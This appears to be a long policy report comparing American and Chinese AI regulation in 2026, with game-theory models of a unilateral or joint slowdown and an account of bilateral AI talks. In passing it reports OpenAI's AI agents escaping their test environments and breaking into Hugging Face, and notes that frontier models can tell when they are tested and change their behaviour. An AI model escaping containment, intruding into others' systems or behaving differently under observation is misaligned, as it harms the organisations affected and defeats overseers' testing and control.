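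That could change if the United States made chip licences conditional on keeping Chinese models out of the same data centres. Many countries would then have to weigh access to the best chips against free models that they can adapt and keep. The condition would be hard to enforce, because anyone can rename a downloaded model within minutes. The condition would also give buyers a reason to try Huawei's Ascend chips once the company has enough to sell.

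## Are American and Chinese AI rules moving apart?

American and Chinese rules differ most on what a public chatbot may write and where its data may go, and that gap shows little sign of closing. Both governments have moved towards deciding who gets access to models that are good at hacking. A company can often serve both countries with the same model, but it will need separate filters, databases and paperwork.

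### How China regulates AI services

China has no single national AI law, as 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted in November. The main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which have been in force since August 2023 and apply to services for the public in mainland China. A company that uses a model only for research or for its own staff is exempt, so the measures leave out much of the factory AI that the government promotes.

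A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launch. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots. The measures also require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that incites subversion, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreads obscene or harmful false information.

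A national standard from 2025 sets tests for these duties. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Without the second limit, a developer could pass by blocking every question that mentioned politics.

Since September 2025 services have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, with both a label that people can see or hear and hidden information in the file that identifies the provider. Social media platforms check for the hidden information and mark posts that contain it. Users can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the service then has to keep a record for at least six months.

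Filing does not end a company's obligations. 每日经济新闻's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report of 6 December, gives the police ministry's view that filing is an entry procedure, not proof of safety. A company that builds a public app on another company's filed model must still register and assess the app. The ministry inspected filed models and services during 2026 and found that most operators concentrated on preventing unacceptable output and had little verifiable control over what happened to the model's output and data. This suggests that operators pay more attention to content rules than to data rules, but the ministry did not give the number of companies, so it is hard to tell how serious the problem is.

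Chinese courts are also working out who pays when AI causes harm. According to Yablonskaya's *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, the Supreme People's Court has said that a provider of generative AI software is liable only if it was at fault. Developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous, and the standard is stricter for robots.

#### The November plan

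On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, said the government would speed up work on a basic and comprehensive AI law. *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (周, 2026) reports that Wang also promised safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI. Companies would have to disclose safety risks and report incidents and software flaws.

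Much of the plan would make compliance easier. Wang promised transition periods for new rules, advice for companies, and "regulatory sandboxes" where they could test products under supervision with more room for mistakes. The government would also review its rules regularly and change those that no longer fit.

The timing of China's AI law is uncertain. The State Council listed the law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it in 2025. In July 2026, the NDRC promised to speed up work on it (IT之家, *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程*, 2026). Technical standards are further along, and the industry ministry had drawn up nearly 200 important ones by August (闫, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*, 2026).

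### How the United States regulates AI

The United States has no general federal AI law either, and nobody needs federal approval to launch a chatbot. Some states have passed their own AI laws. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York has passed a similar law, due to take effect in January 2027.

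Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to list burdensome state laws and consider using federal funds to pressure states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has also gone to court. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

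Two 2026 drafts in Congress would override state AI laws. A House version would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate version would also impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Neither appears to have become law by early December, so the state laws still apply.

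#### The June orders

On 2 June President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order on models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order says that it does not authorise a mandatory licence.

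The scheme may be less voluntary than it sounds. 高 (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* that in late June OpenAI restricted the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and that officials approved each partner. Two weeks earlier, the government had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5. An analyst at Georgetown's CSET told 高 that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk.

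Outsiders cannot check how the scheme works. Officials finished the framework in August but showed the details only to companies, and had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Five Democratic senators asked the White House for its criteria.

A second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), followed on 5 June. It covers AI used by the military, intelligence services and other national-security agencies, and has no direct effect on public chatbots. It tells agencies to adopt the best commercial models quickly. Their contracts must prevent a supplier from disabling a system the military depends on, or substantially changing it without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, with exceptions of up to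 a year.

The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new text gives only "lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum still requires testing and forbids agencies to use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance. But much of the guidance on how to apply it, including a classified annex, was left for later, so it is hard to judge from the public text how strict the new rules are.

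#### Older laws and existing agencies

American agencies also apply general laws to AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against any unfair or deceptive business practice. In a 2024 settlement with the FTC, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 after advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The June order directs the Justice Department to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI for hacking. These powers mostly apply after something has gone wrong, while China's filing system applies before a service opens.

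| Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China: generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 |
| China: labelling rules | In force since September 2025 |
| China: general AI law | Promised, not passed |
| US: California frontier-model law | In force since January 2026 |
| US: New York frontier-model law | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| US: federal override of state laws | Drafts in both houses of Congress |
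| US: voluntary testing of frontier models | Framework finished in August, details not public in September |
| US: national-security memorandum | In force since June 2026 |

### One chatbot in two countries

Suppose a company in Singapore wants to offer a travel chatbot in both the United States and China that answers questions and makes pictures of destinations. The company chooses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models because the Chinese government blocks American models.

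In China the company needs a local business, usually with a Chinese partner, and permission to run an internet service. Alibaba's filing does not cover the new app, so the company has to register it and carry out a security assessment. If it retrains Qwen, it may have to make its own full filing. It also has to keep evidence that staff follow its safety procedures, because the police ministry says procedures it cannot prove it followed may count against it.

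In the United States, the company can launch its chatbot without applying for approval. California's frontier-model law does not apply to it because it did not train a frontier model. But it must have evidence for its advertising claims, follow state privacy laws and get parents' consent before collecting data from children under 13. If the chatbot also acts as a companion, California requires the company to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

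| Part of the service | China | United States | What the company can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to open | Licence, registration and security assessment | None | Little |
| Model | Qwen | Qwen | The same files |
| Limits on answers | Political and other banned content | Few limits set by law | The software, but not the filters |
| Labels | Visible and hidden | Hidden labels on pictures from large services in California | Most of the labelling system |
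| User data | Limits on sending it abroad | Limits on Chinese access to sensitive data | The database design, but not one shared database |
| Protecting vulnerable users | Measures against addiction | Crisis procedures for companion chatbots | Most of the training and tests |

Data is probably the most expensive part to separate. A company needs a government security assessment to send personal data on more than a million people out of China in a year. Since April 2025, an American rule has restricted Chinese access to large collections of sensitive data, such as health information on more than 10,000 Americans. If users mention illnesses when they plan trips, the company can't safely let one support team in Shanghai read every conversation.

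The content rules are less symmetrical. Chinese rules bar a chatbot from giving a Chinese user a frank answer about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, but no general American law requires it to answer an American who asks. A company could therefore legally offer Americans the Chinese version, although many of them would not want it. It would have trouble selling that version to the Pentagon, because the June memorandum forbids national-security agencies from using AI that censors free speech.

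#### Changing the model to fit the law

The company does not need separate technology to comply with each country's laws here. It could run the same Qwen weights in both countries and put a different filter in front of each copy. It could also train an add-on for one country, which might take up a few hundred megabytes, compared with 64 gigabytes for the model.

In February 2025, Perplexity, an American search company, retrained DeepSeek's R1 on some 40,000 example prompts so that it would answer questions on about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors. Perplexity reported that the new version kept its reasoning ability. The company was testing its own product, but the result suggests that a developer can change a model's political behaviour without training a new model from scratch.

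Apple relies on Alibaba's models in China and OpenAI's elsewhere. In November 2026 it completed a Chinese filing that extended Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops, according to a headline on the page of 第一财经's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全 需要我们共同维护* (2026). Customers in China and elsewhere can have much the same features on the same devices, but Apple must manage two suppliers and test their models separately.

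### Where the rules are becoming more alike

Some American and Chinese consumer rules are fairly similar. California's AI Transparency Act, due to apply from August 2026, requires large services to put hidden markers in AI-generated pictures, video and audio, much as China's labelling rules do. Both sides also worry about people becoming too attached to chatbots. California already regulates companion chatbots, and Wang's November plan promises measures against addiction and emotional dependence. Because the American rules are state laws, Congress could override them, which would remove some of the similarity.

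The rules are changing most clearly for models that could help with serious cyberattacks. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) presents the Chinese government's talks with Alibaba and ByteDance about foreign access as a mirror of the American crackdown in June. *China won't stop its AI from going global* reports that the export controls China proposed in October cover computing clusters as well as models and agents.

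But the two governments are restricting different things. China's draft exempts online use, so someone who wanted help with an attack could still use a model's website. The draft looks better suited to protecting Chinese technology than to preventing hacking. The American testing scheme has nearly the opposite gap. It covers closed models but for now leaves out open-weight models, which, unlike closed ones, cannot be withdrawn once released.

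We also can't compare the two governments' thresholds, because the American one is secret and China's proposal is still a draft. Chinese officials want more coordination, and 新浪财经's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对，共研安全治理标* (2026) reports Wang's call for countries to develop safety standards together and warn one another about software flaws. For now, both governments are limiting access, but there is little evidence that they agree on what is too dangerous to release.

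#### Whom access limits delay

Access limits may do less than governments hope, even if the two countries adopt similar ones. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding a model delays only people who can't get an equivalent elsewhere. A well-funded attacker might steal the model, distil it or use a rival foreign model, while a small hospital trying to protect its computers has fewer options.

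Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant average rate. If that rate is λ per year, the chance of having one after *t* years is

1 − e^(−λt)

The paper's basic example uses assumed rather than measured rates, with λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year of restriction, 61% of the attackers would have an equivalent model, but only 50% of the defenders would. Restriction could still be right because it also holds back amateur criminals who have no other source. Each of the four release policies that Commey compares is best under some assumptions.

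The same model can be used to estimate how much a short head start might help trusted partners. Suppose they get an AI model one month before the public and take three months on average to put protections in place. With Commey's rate for attackers, a given partner has only about a 27% chance of finishing before both the public release and the attackers' first substitute. A month therefore helps mainly organisations that can fix their systems quickly. A partner's chance would be lower if a Chinese developer released an equivalent open-weight model, because attackers would find a substitute much sooner, whatever the American government had decided.

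### Does competition loosen the rules?

Many people expect rivalry to weaken AI regulation in both countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the race. There is plenty of American evidence that rivalry weakens regulation. Trump revoked the Biden administration's safety-testing order within days of returning to office, and supporters of the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the country would otherwise lose to China.

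China regulated AI early, and its developers still came within months of the frontier. The government regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022, deepfakes in January 2023 and generative AI that August, nine months after ChatGPT's release. It promoted the industry throughout. Chinese developers have complained mainly about a shortage of chips.

The Chinese government did soften its rules over time. The April 2023 draft made providers responsible for the legality of their training data and required them to guarantee that it was true and accurate. The final version replaced that guarantee with a requirement to take effective measures to improve the data's quality, and it exempted research. The sandboxes promised in November are another concession to companies. China's experience also provides only limited evidence about safety rules, because its main requirements concern the output of services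 offered to the public. A developer can meet them with filters and extra training, while a rule that delayed the training of a powerful model might be a much heavier burden.

American policy became stricter in 2026, even though Chinese competition had not eased. The White House had been removing safety tests, but it began asking for early access to new models, apparently because they were so good at hacking. Rivalry probably made some restrictions more likely, since a government that fears a rival has a reason to keep its best models away from that rival. Such a government may therefore loosen rules for developers at home while tightening them for users abroad.

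American companies also disagree about regulation. 高 reports that OpenAI wants a single federal standard to replace state laws, while Anthropic supports mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. Google proposes an industry-backed body, under federal supervision, to check voluntary safety audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on open-weight models. All of these companies face Chinese competitors, so competition with China alone can't explain why they want different rules.

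## Why is slowing down alone unattractive?

A country that slows its AI development alone loses ground to its rival and removes only part of the danger, because the rival's AI could still cause a disaster that harms both. This is a strong argument against a long unilateral halt, but a much weaker one against a modest slowdown by a country with several times its rival's computing power.

Slowing down became a practical question in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Parrack. In July, according to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In September, Anthropic's chief executive,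 Dario Amodei, went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly.

House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge over China, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Amodei also opposes an American pause without China. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he would support a full pause only if it were global and verifiable.

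### How the argument works

If the US government stopped American companies from training models more capable than today's best, and the Chinese government did nothing, American companies would immediately lose sales of better models. Patients and businesses would wait longer for any benefits from those models. Chinese developers, who are some months behind, would reach the American level and could then pass it. They could also build a dangerous model that American companies had been stopped from building. Americans would still face much of the risk, with less influence over how carefully developers handled it.

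A Chinese pause would achieve even less, because the most capable models, and presumably the most dangerous, come from American laboratories.

If both governments reason like this, both continue, even if each would prefer that both paused. This is a collective-action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) formalizes this problem for national security. The paper assumes that governments value relative capability above absolute safety, because defeat by a rival is an immediate risk and loss of control over AI is a more distant one. Under this assumption, a country that pauses to make its AI safer becomes less secure if its rival continues, so competition drives safety work down to the minimum. This result depends on safety work slowing progress, and not all safety work does.

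### Two games

The choice depends on how much each outcome is worth. The table gives invented scores for two standard games, with a country's own score first and its rival's second.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| You continue, your rival pauses | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| You pause, your rival continues | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Both continue | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

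In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by continuing than by pausing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival pauses, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival continues. Both countries therefore continue and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused. A promise to pause does not help, because each side gains by breaking it.

The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. A country that continues while its rival pauses now scores 3, which is less than the 4 it would get if both paused. The right choice depends on *p*, the chance that the rival pauses:

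Pausing: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*

Continuing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Pausing is better if *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 1 + 2*p* for pausing and 2 + 2*p* for continuing, so pausing is one point worse however much one side trusts the other to pause.

Graylin thinks American officials have picked the wrong game. He would use the stag hunt for commercial competition and the prisoner's dilemma for national security, and he points out that the two countries play both games repeatedly and can see each other's moves. Repetition does help cooperation. Suppose both countries pause in each round until one breaks the deal, after which neither pauses again. The country that breaks the deal gains one point once (4 instead of 3) and loses one point in every later round (2 instead of 3). With these scores, a country does at least as well by keeping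 the deal as long as the chance of another round is always at least one half.

But people who expect AI to give one side a decisive advantage don't expect many more rounds. The threat of retaliation also works only if each country can verify in time whether the other has restarted.

### What turns one game into the other

Beliefs about danger can do it. Assume that the prisoner's dilemma scores leave out the risk of an AI disaster, which would score 0 for both countries. Suppose that such a disaster has probability *d* if either country continues, and cannot happen if both pause. Every score except the 3 for pausing together then shrinks by a factor of 1 − *d*. Continuing while the rival pauses is worth 4(1 − *d*), which falls below 3 once *d* is above 25%. From there on the game is a stag hunt, and pausing is better if

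*p* > (1 − *d*) / (3*d*)

If a country puts the risk of disaster at 30%, it has to be at least 78% sure that its rival will pause before pausing makes sense. The required confidence falls to 50% if it puts the risk at 40%, and to 22% at 60%. Two governments that disagree about the danger may therefore be playing different games, even if they agree about everything else.

In this version it never makes sense to pause while the rival continues, because one country's pause does not reduce *d*. But a race might make AI more dangerous by making both countries hurry. Suppose the risk is 20% when one country develops AI alone. If the risk with two countries racing were above 60%, pausing would be better even for a country certain that its rival would continue.

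Someone who doubts that the winner could dominate the loser should also give a lower score to racing alone. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with a prisoner's dilemma and lower the score for racing together from 2 to 1, because of the risks of accident, misuse and war. They then lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3. They argue that the leader may need AI many steps ahead of its rival's to dominate the rival, and that the rival could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres first. They rate the security of leading AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five means being able to stop the best-resourced states.

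Even with both changes, racing never scores worse than holding back in their table. Both options score 3 if the opponent holds back, but if the opponent races, racing scores 1 and holding back scores 0. Their conclusion that racing is in nobody's interest therefore also depends on their argument that a country's restraint makes its opponent more likely to hold back. That seems reasonable for two governments that watch each other closely, but it is hard to test.

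### Racing to the Precipice

The two games allow only a choice between pausing and continuing. In practice a developer can also take more or fewer precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, model a race in which precautions cost speed. Their model has these variables:

- *n* is the number of teams trying to build the first powerful AI.
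- *c* is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. A high *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the other teams, while a disaster is worth 0 to all.

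Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve by changing its own choice alone. Start with the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those it has now added a risk of *ε*. The gain and loss balance when

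*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. More teams and more enmity therefore make the race more dangerous, and a greater role for skill makes it safer.

The surprising result concerns information. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, for three levels of knowledge.

| Race | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
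|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, since it can win only by cutting safety. If all capabilities are public, the leader has to consider the gap, *Δ*, between itself and the second team. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team would have to cut its own to just below *s* − *Δ* to overtake. It gains nothing by doing so if the leader chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*. With full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. A leader that is 1 or more ahead can choose complete safety.

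The US-China race probably resembles the public case most closely, because developers publish test results and outsiders estimate the gap in months. Better measurement of a narrow lead could make both sides less careful. That doesn't justify keeping inspectors out, however, because Armstrong and colleagues say that agreements could take teams out of the equilibrium altogether, and that secrecy makes those agreements harder to reach. The third row also shows that when enmity is low, making everyone's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

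The model makes the strong assumptions that there is one race with one winner and that only the winner's precautions matter. It also assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by a full unit, and that all teams are equally hostile to one another, know how dangerous their choices are and act on that knowledge. Real teams disagree about the danger, which probably raises the risk, because the least worried team takes the fewest precautions. Developers can also learn from small accidents, which might lower it. The model's percentages are therefore no guide to the real risk, but the link between a close race and weak precautions does not depend on the exact numbers.

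Enmity may also be higher than the model allows. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, which would mean an enmity above 1. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who think that way might accept a risk of more than 10% of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

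### Why equal rules have unequal costs

The games above give both countries the same scores, but the United States and China have different things to lose. A halt to frontier training would normally bar anyone from training a model more capable than the best existing one. American developers would have to stop at once, while Chinese developers could continue until they caught up, so the United States would lose its months-long lead even if both countries complied perfectly. Meanwhile, China could keep putting existing models into factories, cars and robots.

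The effect on the American lead therefore depends on the design of the rule. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute for every one in China. A cap of one unit each would take away eight ninths of American capacity and nothing from China. If each country instead halved its compute, the United States would have 4.5 units and China 0.5, and the ratio would stay the same.

| Rule for both countries | Main cost to the United States | Main cost to China |
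|---|---|---|
| No model better than today's best | Loses its lead | Little until it catches up |
| The same cap on compute | Large if the cap is near China's total | Little or none |
| The same percentage cut in compute | Slower research, but it keeps its advantage | Slower research, and it stays behind |
| Limits on AI in factories, vehicles and robots | Smaller, since its developers concentrate on software | Slows the part of AI its policy favours most |

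Limits on deployment would do some harm to the United States too. If they also covered office work and programming, American developers would lose much of the revenue that pays for their data centres.

Even a guaranteed joint pause can be unattractive to one country if that country gives up more than the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, both countries preferred pausing together (3 each) to continuing together (2 each). Suppose instead that a ceiling on model capability would erase the United States' lead, so that it scores 2 if both pause and 2.5 if both continue. China would catch up, so it scores 4 if both pause and 1.5 if both continue. The United States would refuse to sign, even if both countries were sure to keep their promises. It might accept if China offered something worth more than half a point in return, such as limits on a kind of deployment where China is ahead.

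China has the opposite objection to American proposals. In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government to stop selling powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). This makes sense for a leader that wants to slow down safely, because a follower with fewer chips takes longer to catch up. But China would have to accept a slower frontier and a permanent place behind it. The Chinese experts in Qi's article concluded that both the Americans who want to slow down and those who don't are trying to contain China. The newspaper has its own political purposes, but much in the proposal lends itself to this interpretation.

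Anthropic has argued that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed if the United States first protects its advantage in compute. The company would benefit commercially from tighter limits on its Chinese competitors. Its argument is still plausible, since a country that expects to stay behind may want an agreement that binds the leader. But such a country might instead put all its effort into catching up.

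### Spending part of a lead

The country in the lead can slow down without stopping completely. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should race, partly so that it could later "cash in" some of its lead to make AI safe.

Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and both countries normally progress at the same rate. If American developers slow to three quarters of that rate and Chinese developers don't slow at all, the lead shrinks by three months a year and disappears after two years. By then American developers will have made 18 months of progress instead of 24. A six-month lead thus gives the United States six extra months for safety research in total, however it spreads them out.

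That might be enough time to fix a known problem in one model, but it would be very little for a research field that does not yet know how to control systems much more capable than people.

The United States may have more to give up than a lead of a few months, though. Parrack argues that its real advantage is compute, and that it could cap what its laboratories spend on research while still deploying AI widely. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. These figures are consistent with research speed growing roughly as the square root of compute (√3.5 ≈ 1.9). If that relationship holds, an American laboratory that moved half its research compute to safety would still have 1.75 times as much as its Chinese counterpart and would work about 1.3 times as fast.

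If American research were almost twice as fast in practice, the American lead should have been growing quickly, but tests of models' hacking ability show it holding roughly steady. Followers can copy, so they need less research to make the same progress. An American slowdown could therefore use up the lead sooner than Parrack's figures suggest.

He calculates that if China spent half of its one unit of compute on research, the United States could match this and have 8.5 units left for running AI, about 17 times China's remaining 0.5. That holds if the country matches Chinese research only once. If three competing American companies each matched it separately, 7.5 units would remain, or 15 times as much as China. The advantage is still huge, but a government would have to get rival companies to slow down together, so the collective-action problem exists inside the United States as well as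 between the two countries. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin thinks the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

#### If China follows American models

An American slowdown might also slow China, even without a treaty. *America First*, a 2026 blog post, argues that if Chinese developers make progress largely by distilling American models, they will have less to copy when those models improve more slowly.

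Suppose that half of Chinese progress depends on American progress. If American developers slow by 25%, Chinese developers slow by 12.5%, and a six-month lead lasts four years instead of the two it would last if Chinese developers didn't slow at all. If all Chinese progress depended on copying, the lead would last indefinitely.

The post says this is speculation and that nobody has measured the share. The idea becomes less attractive if American companies slow only their public releases and continue at full speed in private, as the post suggests they could. That would protect the lead and reduce distillation, but it would not prevent an unreleased model from causing an accident inside a laboratory, which is close to what happened with OpenAI's agents.

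#### Safeguards that cost little speed

Some precautions may not use up the lead. Better protection against theft is the clearest example, since a lead is worth very little if a foreign intelligence service can copy the model's weights. Parrack adds that accidents also cause delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, so a steadier pace might have been nearly as fast. This is a reasonable argument for careful work, but we can't tell from one company's bad year how often caution saves as much time as it takes.

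Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, makes a broader version of the argument. He rejects three premises he sees behind the belief that a country must give up regulation to win: that deregulation creates a lasting lead, that rules slow innovation, and that racing ahead makes a country safer.

He argues against the idea of a lasting lead by citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in 13 months. As with the AI Index figure, a small percentage gap is a poor guide to the gap in months. His claim that leads in software are short is stronger. But if a country can catch up within months, it also has less to fear from falling behind for a while.

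Abiri's evidence on innovation comes mostly from other industries. He notes that environmental rules did not destroy carmaking, and cites a research review that found such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. Requiring incident reports and security checks may well have similarly small effects. A rule that stopped a company from training its next model would be a very different kind of burden, and we can infer little about its effects from carmaking.

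He also argues that deregulation leaves a country more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation now, to biological weapons later and eventually to AI that nobody can control. Cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons give a country reasons to regulate even if its rival does not. Rules on who can order synthetic DNA, for example, protect Americans from an American criminal whatever China does.

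### Does talk of a race create one?

Liu and Widder compared how the US government, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek. They describe a cycle in which officials and companies use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof of the race. Their best example is the H800, the cut-down Nvidia chip DeepSeek used to train R1. American officials concluded that US export controls leaked and needed tightening, while Chinese state media concluded that the blockade had failed and China should rely on itself.

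Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the Chinese government is trying to be first to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They warn that it may start if it becomes convinced that the United States is trying. Chinese national policy mostly supports their doubt, though the founders of DeepSeek and Zhipu are aiming for AGI.

Talk can matter a great deal in a stag hunt. If speeches about winning reduce the Chinese government's estimate of *p* from 60% to 40%, its best choice changes from pausing to continuing, even if nothing else has changed. In a prisoner's dilemma the same speeches would make no difference, because both sides would continue anyway. Liu and Widder's argument therefore matters most if the danger is large or the prize for winning is smaller than people think. Rhetoric can't explain all of the rivalry, because American companies would still compete with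 Chinese ones for customers if politicians stopped talking about a race.

### The best reply from those who favour speed

Much of the public case for speed contains little argument. President Trump's version is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks Trump's instinct is right. But some people make a more careful case, and many of them accept that AI is dangerous.

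One argument against slowing down alone is that safety research needs advanced models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this argument fairly, though they oppose racing. Results from weak models may not apply to strong ones, so researchers need strong models to study. They may also need them as assistants, since AI could do much of the safety research. If so, slowing frontier development would also slow safety research.

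Supporters of speed can also argue that a mistaken pause may be hard to undo. A leader that keeps going can still slow down later, when it knows more about the danger, but one that stops unnecessarily may never regain its lead. Developers who ignored the warnings, and who are probably less careful, will then be at the frontier. Delay will also lead to preventable deaths if AI speeds up medicine, as Amodei accepts. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

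As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, if AI develops twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities are also of little use unless a developer can stop when a model fails them. Laws and treaties take time too, and better models do not speed up legislatures much.

The argument for waiting is harder to settle. It is convincing if clear warning signs will appear before a disaster and the leader will act on them, but neither is certain. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour, so a dangerous model might look safe. A government under pressure from a close rival might also find a reason to keep going after each warning. Anyone who wants to race now and slow down later should be able to say in advance which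 test results or accidents would make them stop.

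## Could the two governments slow down together?

The American and Chinese governments could probably agree on warnings about AI accidents and on measures against hackers and terrorists, but a joint limit on frontier models looks unlikely in the near future. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and nothing they agreed to would stop or delay a training run. Outsiders can find many of the largest data centres, but they can't yet prove what the chips inside are doing.

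### What the 2026 summits produced

A few days after President Trump visited Beijing in May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would look for ways to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", Semafor reported. American and Chinese officials had held such talks once before, in Geneva in May 2024. That meeting ended without a joint statement or any specific project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

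When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), closely matches the White House text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House also announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list still calls it AI.

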